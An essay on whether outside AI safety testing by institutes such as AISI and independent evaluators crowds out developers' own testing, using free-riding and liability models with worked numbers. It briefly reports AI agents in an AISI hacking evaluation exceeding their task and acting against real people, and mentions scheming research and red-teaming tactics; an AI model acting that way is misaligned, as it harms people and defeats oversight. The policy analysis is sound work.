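# Does government and third-party testing of AI models crowd out developers' own scrutiny?

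## Who tests an AI model before release, and what does each tester do?

Companies that build the most capable AI models test them for dangers before public release. They check, for instance, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. Until 2023 they did this largely alone. Since then, governments have set up institutes that also test models, and a small field of independent evaluators has developed. Outside testing means testing of a model or its safeguards by anyone other than the developer. Pre-deployment testing means testing by anyone before public release.

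Suppose a developer knows that a government institute will test its next model for hacking ability, which the developer's own security specialists could also measure. The developer may have its specialists do less because the institute will do the work, change nothing, or have them do more because it would rather find a problem itself than hear of it from officials. The value of the institute's work depends heavily on which of these happens. If the developer cuts back by as much as the institute adds, the public has paid for a second tester and the model has been examined no more than before.

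Economists speak of crowding out when public spending displaces private spending. In AI testing, it means that outside testing causes a developer to scrutinize its own model less. The developer's scrutiny consists of the staff time, computing power, tests, internal review and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) it uses to look for dangers in the model. Suppose the developer would have spent 100 staff-days on hacking tests, and an outside tester adds 40. If the developer cuts its own testing to 80 days in response, crowding out is partial, and the total still rises to 120. If it cuts to 60, crowding out is complete, and the total stays at 100. If it cuts to 50, crowding out is more than complete, and the total falls to 90. If outside testing instead leads the developer to increase its own testing to 110 days, that is crowding in.

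Outside testing crowds out a developer's own testing when the developer does less than it would have done otherwise. A developer whose testing grows from 100 days to 150 between two models still shows crowding out if it would have reached 180 without the institute. One possible cause is free-riding, which means doing less of a shared task because one expects another party's work to cover it. Another is that the engineers who would have run the tests are busy setting up access for the outside testers.

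### From training to release

Testing starts inside the company. Most large developers have a safety framework, a published policy on which dangers they test for and how they respond to the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, describes two stages of testing that internal teams typically carry out under such frameworks. In the first, they test whether the model crosses a set capability threshold, such as giving substantial help with a biological or chemical weapon. These teams have more access than any other tester, both to the model throughout its training and to the people who built it. Their only deadline is the company's own release date. In November 2026, Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that developers were running such tests throughout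 development and no longer relied on a final check before launch.

If the model crosses a threshold, the developer adds safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests and filtering out dangerous answers, and then tests them. Internal red-teamers try to get past the safeguards with misleading instructions, role-play and repeated questioning, and the developer judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A model's refusal of one blunt request is weak evidence that its safeguards work. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued in a paper that month that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how a model behaves as a conversation develops.

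Outside testers usually come in late in development, when the developer gives them access to a checkpoint, a saved copy of the model from some point in its training. This copy may differ from the version the public gets. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) lists what it needs from developers in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. AISI wants the version meant for release and a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse harmful requests. It wants to be able to switch the safeguards on and off, and to fine-tune the model (train it a little further on chosen tasks). It also asks for technical discussions with the company's testers and for the results of the company's internal tests, which it uses to calibrate its own.

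AISI plans its work in tiers. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting. If they find something worrying, AISI runs a standard round with some manual probing, which takes another one to two weeks. Full expert red-teaming, sometimes with studies of how much the model helps human volunteers, can take several weeks. To save time, AISI designs its experiments and drafts the format of its reports before it receives the model.

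Independent evaluators often have less time than the deeper tiers of testing need. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that outsiders often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a release. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test GPT-6 Astra but received four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. The developer therefore tends to do the work that takes several weeks, or it waits until after release.

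Once it has its own results and the outside testers' reports, the developer decides whether to release the model. It releases the model with a system card, a report that describes the tests and their results. The card usually covers outside tests too, though NPR found that there can be little detail about how testers reached their results. Some evaluators publish their full reports separately.

AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) warns that risks now emerge earlier, during development. An outside tester who sees a checkpoint two weeks before launch can do little about a danger that arose months before. In most cases, only the developer is scrutinizing the model during those months.

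### The outside testers in late 2026

The UK founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and added a team on criminal misuse, according to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. The institute is part of the Cabinet Office and is funded by taxpayers. It reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It has tested whether models can help with chemical and biological weapons or hacking, whether they can act without human direction, how they affect society, and how strong their safeguards are.

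For a hacking test called Zero Energy, AISI built a simulated company network with the security firm SpecterOps and asked AI models to seize control of the research division's systems. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the network took five months to build, and AISI expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. In results that AISI published in December, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, with its safeguards disabled. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). Nearly all the effort therefore goes into building the test, and a developer that could rely on AISI's result would not have to build such a test itself. But AISI prefers not to reveal its full methods to companies, so a developer without a comparable test could not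 simply rerun AISI's on its next checkpoint.

A developer also cannot be sure that the outside test will take place. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking evaluations had gone beyond their task and acted against real people. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its evaluation activity only around the start of October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Unnamed sources told Politico that in September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, could not get either company to confirm this. The December results show that AISI has since tested at least some new OpenAI models. Still, a developer that had cut its own hacking tests that summer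 because it expected AISI to run some could have ended up with neither its own tests nor AISI's.

The American counterpart began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology in the Commerce Department. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its tasks include making voluntary agreements with developers and running unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). That month, the company Scale AI published the first test from its partnership with CAISSI, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses,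 according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

The center is small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, from November, put its funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. It had no permanent leader then and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing new models in August. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House did not publish it. Without the framework or the center's results, people outside the government and the companies can hardly tell which dangers the American tests cover, let alone whether developers rely on those tests.

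Among the independent evaluators, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own, including AI research. NPR reported that METR takes no payment from AI companies or their staff, but it uses their products for free and has disclosed that this gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from the people in charge of it. SecureBio covers biology, and Irregular, a commercial security firm whose clients include developers, tests hacking ability. Andrew Freedman, who heads the nonprofit Fathom, estimates that the whole field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Under a newer arrangement, which began in September 2026, staff of the consulting firm Accenture work inside Anthropic with employee-like access.

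Developers mostly decide whether these groups get access, and for how long. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". This complicates the question of crowding out, because a developer that controls how much internal and outside testing takes place may increase both at once, for instance when it is worried about a model, without either increase causing the other.

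### Who answers for the result

Government testing began with the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. Leaders of ten countries and the European Union, together with ten companies, endorsed a statement on testing. *Safety Testing* (2023), the UK government's text of the statement, calls the safety of advanced AI a "shared responsibility". It says developers must devise and conduct safety tests, and governments have an "increasing role" in seeing that external evaluations happen.

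Ministers described the agreement more boldly. In a press release that day, the UK government (2023) announced a move away from responsibility for determining safety "sitting solely with the companies". Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, said the world should not rely on developers to "mark their own homework". But *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding paper for the new institute, said that it would not designate any system as safe, would not be responsible for release decisions and was not a regulator. AISI later explained this caution by saying that the scientific methods were too immature for outside tests to certify anything. In October 2026 it still said it did not want to mandate requirements for developers.

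Companies were no longer to be solely responsible for judging safety, but the institute that was to share the work declined to make that judgment. A developer could reasonably read the press release to mean that a government test does part of its safety work, while the institute could reasonably read its founding paper to mean that its test is one input for a company that has examined everything else. Both could then miss a danger that each expected the other to check for.

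In Zero Energy, AISI's simulated network had no cloud identity services, although AISI noted that most organisations rely on them. If a weaker model failed on this network and its developer concluded that the model posed no hacking risk in general, the developer would have no evidence about cloud systems, while AISI might reasonably assume that the company had tested those itself. AISI says it picks areas where its work will not duplicate efforts elsewhere, which is a sensible use of public money provided that those efforts take place.

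The Bletchley text makes developers responsible for testing and does not reduce that duty because others also test. But it sets no required amount of testing. A developer that halved its hacking tests because AISI had begun its own could still meet the duty, since it would still be devising and conducting tests.

### Repeating, extending and checking

Outside testers do at least three different jobs, and the risk of crowding out differs among them. The Frontier Model Forum classifies these jobs as confirmation, robustness and supplementation. For judging that risk, a more useful distinction is whether the outsider repeats the developer's test, tests something different, or checks the developer's claims.

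Whether a developer can cut a test that an outsider also runs depends largely on who has to go first, even though duplicate tests look like the easiest to cut. For example, AISI and the developer may both measure how well a model breaks into networks. In a strict replication, the outsider reruns the developer's own tests on a near-identical model with the original prompts and scoring rules, so the developer must have run them already. The developer may run them less carefully if it expects someone else to catch the errors, but it cannot skip them. If the outsider uses its own version of the measurement, the developer can skip its tests.

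When an outsider tests something different, the developer's existing tests remain as useful as they were. METR's long tasks, for example, can't substitute for a company's chemistry questions. The risk is that the developer will not build tests it otherwise would have. The Forum, which is the companies' own association, maintains that outside assessments "complement – but do not replace" internal safety work, but this is a stated position and not a finding about how companies behave. The same report lists as an advantage of outside experts that developers can draw on them "without maintaining large standing teams across every possible risk domain". If a company would have hired biologists but calls on SecureBio instead, it has reduced its own scrutiny by the definition above. That may or may not do harm. SecureBio's specialists may well be better than any the company would have hired, but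 they had four business days with GPT-6 Astra, and a permanent team could have followed the model through months of training.

A reviewer who checks claims reads the developer's test designs and its reasoning from results to conclusions, then judges whether the evidence supports those conclusions. For example, the reviewer might object that a quiz on microbes measures textbook knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon. A company that has run no tests has nothing to submit, so it is hard to imagine this kind of review crowding out developers' testing entirely, though developers may shift effort from testing to paperwork that will satisfy the reviewer. The Forum concedes that a system may not work in practice as its documents describe, and that a review of methods cannot catch errors that appear only when somebody runs the test.

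## Why might outside testing lead a developer to test less?

A developer can most easily cut its own tests when an outsider measures the same thing. For example, AISI and a company may both test a model's ability to hack. In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, the economist Hal Varian modelled a similar problem among the programmers and administrators who keep a computer system running. They all benefit if the system runs reliably, no matter who put in the effort, so each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

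### Who does the work in Varian's model

Two parties each choose how much effort to make, x₁ and x₂. Party 1's payoff is P(F(x₁, x₂))v₁ − c₁x₁, where F describes how the two efforts combine, and party 2's payoff has the same form. For AI testing, P can stand for the probability that someone finds a dangerous flaw before release. Finding it is worth v₁ to party 1, and each unit of party 1's effort costs it c₁.

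Varian considers three ways of combining the two parties' efforts into F. Under total effort, F is the sum of the two, so a day's work counts the same whoever does it. Several people reading through a model's answers for dangerous advice come close to this. Under the weakest link, F is the smaller effort. If one party tests for hacking and the other for chemical weapons, neglect by either may let a danger through. Under the best shot, F is the larger effort. AISI's Zero Energy network is an example, since a developer that also ran an easier hacking test would learn little more.

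The argument for crowding out assumes that the chance of success depends on the combined effort of the developer and the institute. The developer takes the institute's effort as given and keeps testing until the expected benefit of one more unit of effort equals its cost, v₁P′(x₁ + x₂) = c₁, where P′ is the extra chance of success from a little more total effort. Varian assumes that this extra chance shrinks as total effort grows, which is reasonable if testers find the easiest flaws first.

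Under the stopping rule, the developer wants a fixed total amount of testing, so it does whatever part of that total the institute does not. The developer in the previous section would run 100 staff-days of hacking tests without outside testing. If the institute has committed to 40 days, the developer runs 60. Crowding out is complete, because each outside day replaces one of the developer's own.

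The result is more extreme if the institute also chooses its effort freely. Each party then has its own target for the total amount of testing, and the party with the higher ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, has the higher target. Suppose the developer would stop at a total of 100 days and the institute at 140. At 100 days the institute wants to continue, and as it adds days the developer withdraws its own. They end in a Nash equilibrium, where neither gains by changing its effort alone, with the institute doing all 140 days and the developer none. In general, the party with the highest benefit-cost ratio does all the work and the others free-ride (Varian's Fact 1). The developer and the institute can share the work only if their ratios are equal.

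Total testing has still risen from 100 days to 140, even though the developer has stopped. If the institute's target were 60 days, the institute would not test and the developer would still test for 100 days. When both choose at the same time, the total never falls below what the developer would have done alone.

Total testing falls short of what would be best for the developer and the institute together (Varian's Fact 3). Suppose the share of flaws found is P = 1 − e^(−x), where x is total effort, so that each unit of effort removes the same fraction of the flaws still hidden. Assume that finding a flaw is worth 10 to the developer, whose effort costs 1 per unit, and 30 to the institute, whose effort costs 2 per unit because it knows the model less well. Each party stops testing when the share of flaws still hidden equals its cost divided by its value (c/v), which is 10% for the developer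 and 6.7% for the institute. The institute therefore does all the work and misses 6.7% of the flaws. It would be best for the two together if the developer, whose effort costs less, did the testing and continued until only 2.5% remained. There is thus too little testing, and it is done by what Varian calls the "wrong" party.

### When one party goes first

The order matters if whoever goes second can see what the other has done. With the same numbers, a developer that goes first does no testing, because it knows the institute will then bring the miss rate down to 6.7%. That is better than the 10% the developer would have settled for on its own, and it happens without any work by the developer.

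An institute that goes first also does nothing, because the developer will then test until 10% of flaws remain. That gives the institute a payoff of 27, compared with about 22.6 if it did all the testing itself. The miss rate is therefore 10% when the developer does the testing and 6.7% when the institute does. Varian's general results (Facts 10 and 11) are that moving in sequence never gives more reliability than moving at the same time, and that the most reliable order has the party with the lower benefit-cost ratio go first. In this example that party is the developer, which does nothing when it goes first. The order makes no difference if the institute values a find far more than the developer does. An institute that valued a find at 300 would do all the testing whether it went first or second.

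In AI testing, either the developer or the government can move first. A developer may run few tests during months of training, and a government testing institute learns this only when it asks for the internal results. But if the government announces the institute's budget and programme before a model exists, the developer can take them into account when deciding how much to test.

*Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested these predictions in a laboratory. Two players each divided 17 tokens between a private account, which paid only that player, and a shared account, which paid both players at different rates. When the two rates were fairly close, total contributions were lowest if the player with the higher rate went first, as Varian's model predicts. When the rates were far apart, the order did not affect the total, which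 also fits the model.

However, the players free-rode less than the theory predicts. Those who went second sometimes punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, and this led first movers to give more. An institute could hardly punish a developer for testing too little in this way, because testing less itself would leave the public exposed. Gächter and colleagues also review fundraising studies in which early gifts increased later ones. In one, later contributions rose nearly six-fold when the researchers raised the initial contribution from 10% to 67% of the campaign's goal. One explanation is that donors take a large early gift as a sign that the cause is worth supporting. Varian's model leaves out such signals, because both parties already know what success is worth.

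### When every tester misses some flaws

*Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) models a team of n people looking for the same error. Each works independently and misses it with probability m, so all of them miss it with probability mⁿ, whereas Varian's total-effort case adds up individual efforts. If the error gets through, every member suffers the same punishment, B. Each member chooses how careful to be by weighing the expected punishment against the cost of care, c(m), which rises more and more steeply as m approaches zero.

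According to Cheng's Lemma 1, each member of a team takes less care as the team grows. A member's care makes a difference only when everyone else has missed the error, which happens less often with more colleagues. The team as a whole may miss more or fewer errors, depending on how demanding it is to take care.

Each member chooses the miss rate m at which the marginal benefit of care equals its marginal cost, or π₀mⁿ⁻¹B = −c′(m), where π₀ is the chance that there is an error. Multiplying both sides by m shows that the joint miss rate, mⁿ, is proportional to −m·c′(m). An extra tester makes every member take less care, so m rises. The joint miss rate then falls only if the marginal cost of care, −c′(m), falls by a larger percentage than m rises. Cheng's Proposition 2 states this condition as an elasticity greater than 1.

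Suppose first that a tester must spend k ln(1/m) to reach a miss rate of m, where k is a constant. Halving the miss rate then costs the same whether it falls from 40% to 20% or from 10% to 5%, and the elasticity is exactly 1. If one tester alone would miss 10% of flaws, two testers who behave alike each miss 31.6%, and together they still miss 10%, because 0.316 × 0.316 ≈ 0.1. Each spends half of what the single tester spent, so crowding out is complete. This is Varian's total-effort model with x = ln(1/m), so the testers could also split the effort unevenly, with one missing 20% of flaws and the other 50%.

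If care costs k(1/m − 1), each further halving of m costs twice as much as the one before. The elasticity is then 2, and a second tester helps. One tester working alone misses 10%, while two testers each miss 21.5% but together miss 4.6%.

| Cost of care | Testers | Each misses | All miss | Each spends | Total spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k ln(1/m) | 1 | 10% | 10% | 2.30k | 2.30k |
| k ln(1/m) | 2 | 31.6% | 10% | 1.15k | 2.30k |
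| k ln(1/m) | 3 | 46.4% | 10% | 0.77k | 2.30k |
| k(1/m − 1) | 1 | 10% | 10% | 9.00k | 9.00k |
| k(1/m − 1) | 2 | 21.5% | 4.6% | 3.64k | 7.28k |
| k(1/m − 1) | 3 | 31.6% | 3.2% | 2.16k | 6.49k |

If the effort needed to find more flaws rises at the steeper rate, two testers together use about a fifth fewer staff-days than one did, yet they miss fewer than half as many flaws. This is because each does only the early part of the search, which takes the least effort. Crowding out is more than complete in staff-days, since the developer cuts more than the outside tester adds, but it is only partial in flaws found. Someone who looked only at how many hours the developer had cut could conclude that outside testing had made the model less safe, when it had made it safer. Free-riding still wastes about 40% of what the second tester could have added, because two testers who each kept to a 10% miss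 rate would together miss only 1%.

A second tester can also do harm. If the cost of care is 2k(1 − √m), where m is a tester's miss rate, the elasticity is one half, and two testers who behave alike jointly miss 21.5% where one alone would have missed 10%. This formula makes the cost of missing nothing finite, which Cheng's assumptions rule out, so it can describe only part of the range. The outcome in which both behave alike is also fragile. If either tester does slightly more than the other, the other cuts back by a larger proportion, until one does all the testing and the joint miss rate returns to 10%.

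### When testers cannot see each other's work

*Monitoring a Common Agent* (Khalil, Martimort and Parigi, 2005) studies two investors who finance the same entrepreneur. Only the entrepreneur knows how much profit the project made. Each investor can demand a payment, and can also pay for monitoring, such as by auditors and lawyers, to uncover profit and claim half of it. If one investor alone would uncover a share p₁ of the profit and the other a share p₂, together they uncover p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂. The same formula gives the share of flaws that Cheng's independent testers would find.

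Khalil and colleagues find that two investors who can verify each other's monitoring but negotiate their payments separately monitor more than they would if they merged. Each bears only half the cost of monitoring. Half of what the monitoring uncovers goes to the other investor, which should make each less keen on it, but another incentive cancels this out. Heavier monitoring by one investor makes profits look low to the other, who then demands a smaller payment. In equilibrium neither is fooled, but they still monitor too much.

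Investors monitor less when they cannot verify each other's efforts, and sometimes less than a merged investor would. When profits are high, they stop monitoring altogether and accept a fixed payment. Many equilibria are possible, and which one occurs depends on the investors' expectations. If they expect little monitoring from each other, they do little themselves.

The two investors are more like AISI and METR examining the same company than like AISI and the company, because outsiders watch the developer. The model is therefore more relevant to whether outside testers leave work to one another. Its only lesson for the developer's own scrutiny is that effort is easy to cut when nobody else can verify it. AISI has a partial check on that effort, because it asks to see a company's internal results. "Excessive" also has a narrower meaning in the model than in AI testing. The investors' monitoring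 only changes who gets the money, so society loses whatever they spend on it, whereas a second test of an AI model may find a danger that the first one missed.

### Diffused responsibility and resented control

Staff may also do less even if nobody decided to rely on outsiders. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, put students in separate rooms to discuss personal problems over an intercom. The students then heard a recording of what sounded like another participant having a seizure. Some believed only they could hear it, while others believed one or four other students were also listening. They could not find out what anyone else was doing.

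Of those who thought they were alone, 85% went for help before the voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. If people in real groups behaved like this, Darley and Latané's formula puts the chance that at least one would have gone for help by then at about 85% for one person, 86% for two and 84% for five. Extra bystanders would have added almost nothing to that chance, much as in Cheng's model when the cost of care is k ln(1/m). Help would also have come later in larger groups. At 45 seconds, about half of those who thought they were alone had responded, but none of those who thought four others were listening had.

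Participants in the larger groups said afterwards that they had been aware of the others but that this had not affected their behavior. They were probably mistaken, since they responded less often than participants in smaller groups. A developer's staff might also sincerely but mistakenly say that an institute's tests had not affected their own.

The experiment was small, with 13 people tested at each of the smallest and largest group sizes, and the participants were strangers with no assigned duty to act. An AI safety team has assigned tasks and weeks to ask the institute what it plans to test. Diffusion of responsibility seems less likely for a test that a developer's safety framework assigns to a particular person than for a danger that nobody has been assigned to test for.

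The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld studied a different reaction in their experiment on the hidden costs of control. One participant, the agent, chose how much to do for another, the principal, who could first impose a minimum. Most agents did less when the principal imposed one, which would not happen if they cared only about money. Most of those who did less said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust and a limit on their freedom. Agents also believed, correctly, that principals who imposed a minimum expected less from them than principals who did not.

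The experiment is more relevant to a compulsory test with a pass mark than to a voluntary government test, which imposes no minimum. Safety researchers who had probed a model out of professional pride might do only what the compulsory test required. Their effort could also fall in areas that the institute does not test, because they would be reacting out of resentment and not relying on the institute to find problems. For example, resentment over an official hacking test could lead them to test the model less on chemistry. But the experiment's participants were individuals reacting to another person's distrust, while a company's testing budget depends on managers who may not take an official test personally.

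### How well the theory fits AI testing

In Varian's total-effort model, a day of outside work fully replaces a day of the developer's. Outsiders seldom have enough access to replace the developer's work this fully. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluators often have only black-box access, so they can question a model and read its answers but cannot examine its internal workings. They also get limited technical information and little time. For example, Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

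If poor access makes a day of outside testing worth only 0.3 of a developer's day, 40 outside days are equivalent to 12 of the developer's own. A developer that wants the equivalent of 100 days then cuts its own testing to 88, and the model gets as much scrutiny as before. The cut is small, but it fully offsets the useful work done by outside testers. A developer that wrongly counts the 40 outside days at full value cuts its testing to 60, and the model gets the equivalent of only 72. Poor access therefore limits how much a well-informed developer will cut, but makes a cut by an overconfident one more dangerous. Charnock and colleagues say that companies "increasingly rely" on external evaluations to judge whether a model is safe to release. This does not establish crowding out, since a company can do that without reducing its own tests, but it makes overconfidence a serious possibility.

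If outside testers had better access, their work would be a closer substitute for the developer's own, and the developer would have more reason to cut back. Better access would also take up more staff time. Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may lack the staff time and experience to protect their secrets during deeper evaluations. They suggest common standards, which would shorten negotiations, and a dedicated liaison to manage each evaluation. If the developer's own testers have to support outside evaluations, internal testing falls even though nobody meant to free-ride. But outsiders with better access would also find more flaws, and this gain could easily be larger than the loss of internal testing.

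Tests of different dangers cannot replace one another, so the theory predicts cuts mainly where tests overlap. Even when both parties test for the same danger, they may find different flaws. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that AISI and CAISI have found safety problems before release that developers then fixed. A developer might also move specialists it no longer needs for hacking tests to chemistry tests, in which case its overall scrutiny would not shrink. The least-tested danger may determine whether a release goes wrong. Varian's weakest-link model would then apply, and more effort by one party would give the other a reason to do more, up to its own target.

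The parties also have different amounts to lose. In Cheng's model every tester faces the same punishment, but much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on the public. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that developers have misaligned incentives, because they pursue capabilities, speed and market position while deciding whether their own systems are too risky to release. In Varian's terms, this lowers a developer's v and makes it more likely to free-ride. But the developer already has the model and the people who built it, so its c is also lower, which makes it less likely to free-ride. Liability rules and the embarrassment of having an outsider find a flaw first can also affect who free-rides. We therefore cannot tell from the theory which party will do so in general.

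In both models, each party wants to find the flaws, but a developer in a hurry may prefer not to find one that would delay its launch. Such a developer would have tested little anyway, so an institute's tests can displace less of its testing than they can at a developer that already tests a great deal.

Varian's prediction that one party will do nothing does not apply well to AI testing. The odd result that reliability is highest when the developer does nothing does not apply well either, because it requires an institute that can do the whole job, and outsiders usually get involved too late for that. The milder prediction, that a developer will do less of the work it expects an outsider to do too, requires only that the outside test makes some of the developer's own work less valuable to the developer, and that the developer expects the test to happen.

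That expectation can be wrong, as AISI's pause in August 2026 showed. In the earlier case, where care costs k ln(1/m) and a developer alone would miss 10% of flaws, suppose the developer sees a 50% chance that an outsider who misses 31.6% of flaws will test the model. The developer then tests less carefully and misses 15.2%. If the outsider tests the model, 4.8% of flaws get past both of them, and if not, all 15.2% reach the public. On average, 10% of flaws still reach the public, but the models that no outsider tested are more dangerous than they would have been if nobody had expected an outside test.

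## When would outside testing lead a developer to test more?

In practice, a developer may care a great deal about who finds a flaw, though in the free-riding models it cares only that somebody does. If the company's own staff find that a new model will help plan a cyberattack, they can fix the problem quietly. If AISI finds it a week before launch, the company may have to postpone the release and explain to its board or the press why its own tests missed it. A developer that fears these losses, called the exposure cost, has a reason to test harder when it knows an outsider will test too.

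### Weighing exposure against release

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when this fear outweighs the temptation to free-ride. Suppose a new model contains a dangerous flaw with probability p. If the developer finds the flaw, it fixes it at no cost. If the developer misses it, an outsider finds it with probability q, and the developer pays the exposure cost, D. If the outsider misses it too, the flaw reaches the public and the developer bears a loss, L, from lawsuits and lost customers. For the developer, the value of finding every flaw instead of none is

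p[L + q(D − L)].

Without outside testing, q is zero and the value of the developer's own testing is pL. Outside testing raises that value only when D exceeds L. Suppose p is 0.2, L is 10, and q rises from 0 to 0.5. If D is 4, the value falls from 2 to 1.4, so the developer has less reason to test. If D is 15, the value rises from 2 to 2.5.

To turn these values into amounts of testing, suppose that testing enough to miss only a share m of flaws costs the developer k ln(1/m), as in the earlier example based on Cheng's model. The developer then tests until m equals k divided by the value of detection. With k = 0.2, a developer working alone misses 10% of flaws. The outsider finds half of the flaws the developer misses.

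| Situation | L | D | Value of detection | Developer misses | Reach the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outside testing | 10 | – | 2.0 | 10% | 10% |
| Outside testing, low exposure cost | 10 | 4 | 1.4 | 14.3% | 7.1% |
| Outside testing, high exposure cost | 10 | 15 | 2.5 | 8% | 4% |
| Outside testing, low exposure cost, safe harbour | 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 28.6% | 14.3% |

When D is 4, the developer tests less, but fewer flaws reach the public than before because the outsider more than makes up for the extra flaws the developer misses. If D were zero, the developer would miss 20% of flaws and the outsider would catch half of those, so 10% would reach the public, the same share as without outside testing. So in this example, outside testing reduces the flaws that reach the public even when the exposure cost is small, but it makes the developer test more only when that cost is large.

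D can exceed L because L is an average over all the flaws a developer might release, including those that nobody exploits or traces back to the company. If a flaw would cost the company 100 in a disaster, but the chance of that disaster is only 5%, L is 5. The embarrassment of an outsider's finding, by contrast, is certain and comes before launch. The economist Steven Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* gives two reasons why L tends to be too low: victims may not sue, and a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it has done. Both apply to an AI model that helps someone cause a catastrophe. The case for crowding in is therefore strongest for dangers that fall mostly on other people, which are largely the ones that government institutes test for.

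However, D may be low too. AISI does not decide on releases, and it describes itself partly as a constructive partner that tells developers about specific attacks so they can improve their safeguards. If AISI reports an attack privately and the company fixes it quickly, being caught does the company almost no damage. An evaluator that publishes its findings can do more damage, but developers mostly choose which evaluators get access. AISI still calls independent evaluations "a critical part of incentivising best efforts at improving safety", and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. These expectations are reasonable, but neither source measures whether developers respond this way.

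*Competition or Compensation* (Taylor and Wiggins 1997) compares two ways for a manufacturer to get good parts from a supplier. In the "American" system, the buyer puts each contract out to bid, places large orders and inspects the goods. In the "Japanese" system, the buyer does not inspect the goods but places small, repeated orders at a premium, so the supplier has a valuable relationship to lose. Which system is cheaper depends on the cost of setting up production relative to the cost of inspection. Similarly, a developer with loyal business customers may already have a high L, so an inspection would add less to its reasons for testing.

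A legal minimum level of safety can also put pressure on a developer, but theorists disagree about its effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a company that builds a general AI model and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. In one example, a weak safety requirement on the second company makes the final product less safe than no requirement would. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, finds no such effect when several companies build on the same AI model, compete for customers and bargain over fees. A minimum on either the developer or those companies raises investment in safety, although a strict one may drive the developer out of the market. Without regulation, Tsoy's developer tends to invest too little because those companies keep part of the benefit of a safer model. Neither paper models an outside tester, and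 Tsoy's covers everyday errors such as bad legal advice from a chatbot, not catastrophes.

### What a safe harbour does to the calculation

A safe harbour lowers L in the formula by reducing a company's legal liability if it has passed a set test or audit. Suppose that passing the outside test cuts L from 10 to 3 while D stays at 4. The value of detection falls to 0.7, about a third of what it was with no outside testing, and the developer then misses 28.6% of flaws. The outsider catches half of those, but 14.3% still reach the public, compared with 10% when the developer worked alone.

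Because D now exceeds L, outside testing increases the developer's effort, but only compared with a developer that has the same legal protection and no outside test. Detection would be worth 0.6 to that developer. Someone who used that baseline would report crowding in, even though the test and the protection together had cut the developer's effort sharply compared with having neither.

A supporter of safe harbours could reply that, under a voluntary scheme, the developer would refuse the outside test without one. The fair comparison is then between a test with a safe harbour and no outside test. In this example, the public still gains as long as the safe harbour leaves L above 6. A small discount in return for a good test may therefore be worth giving, but the harm from a large one can outweigh the test's benefit.

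The economics of accident law supports keeping some liability in place. In Shavell's model, the regulator knows too little about the risks to set perfect standards, and liability is too weak for the reasons given above. Shavell concludes that it is generally best to use both. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson find in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (1990) that liability for negligence works poorly on its own when there is uncertainty, and that adding safety standards can correct this. When both are used, the best standard is lower than it would be without liability, because fear of being sued leads companies to take further care. If lawmakers set this lower standard and later add a safe harbour for companies that meet it, the standard will be too low.

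*The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* also concludes that the safety standard should be lower than the level of care that courts demand when money cannot fully compensate an accident's victims, for example because they have died. The paper notes that this fits the legal doctrine under which breaking a safety rule counts as negligence, but following one does not by itself protect a company from a negligence claim.

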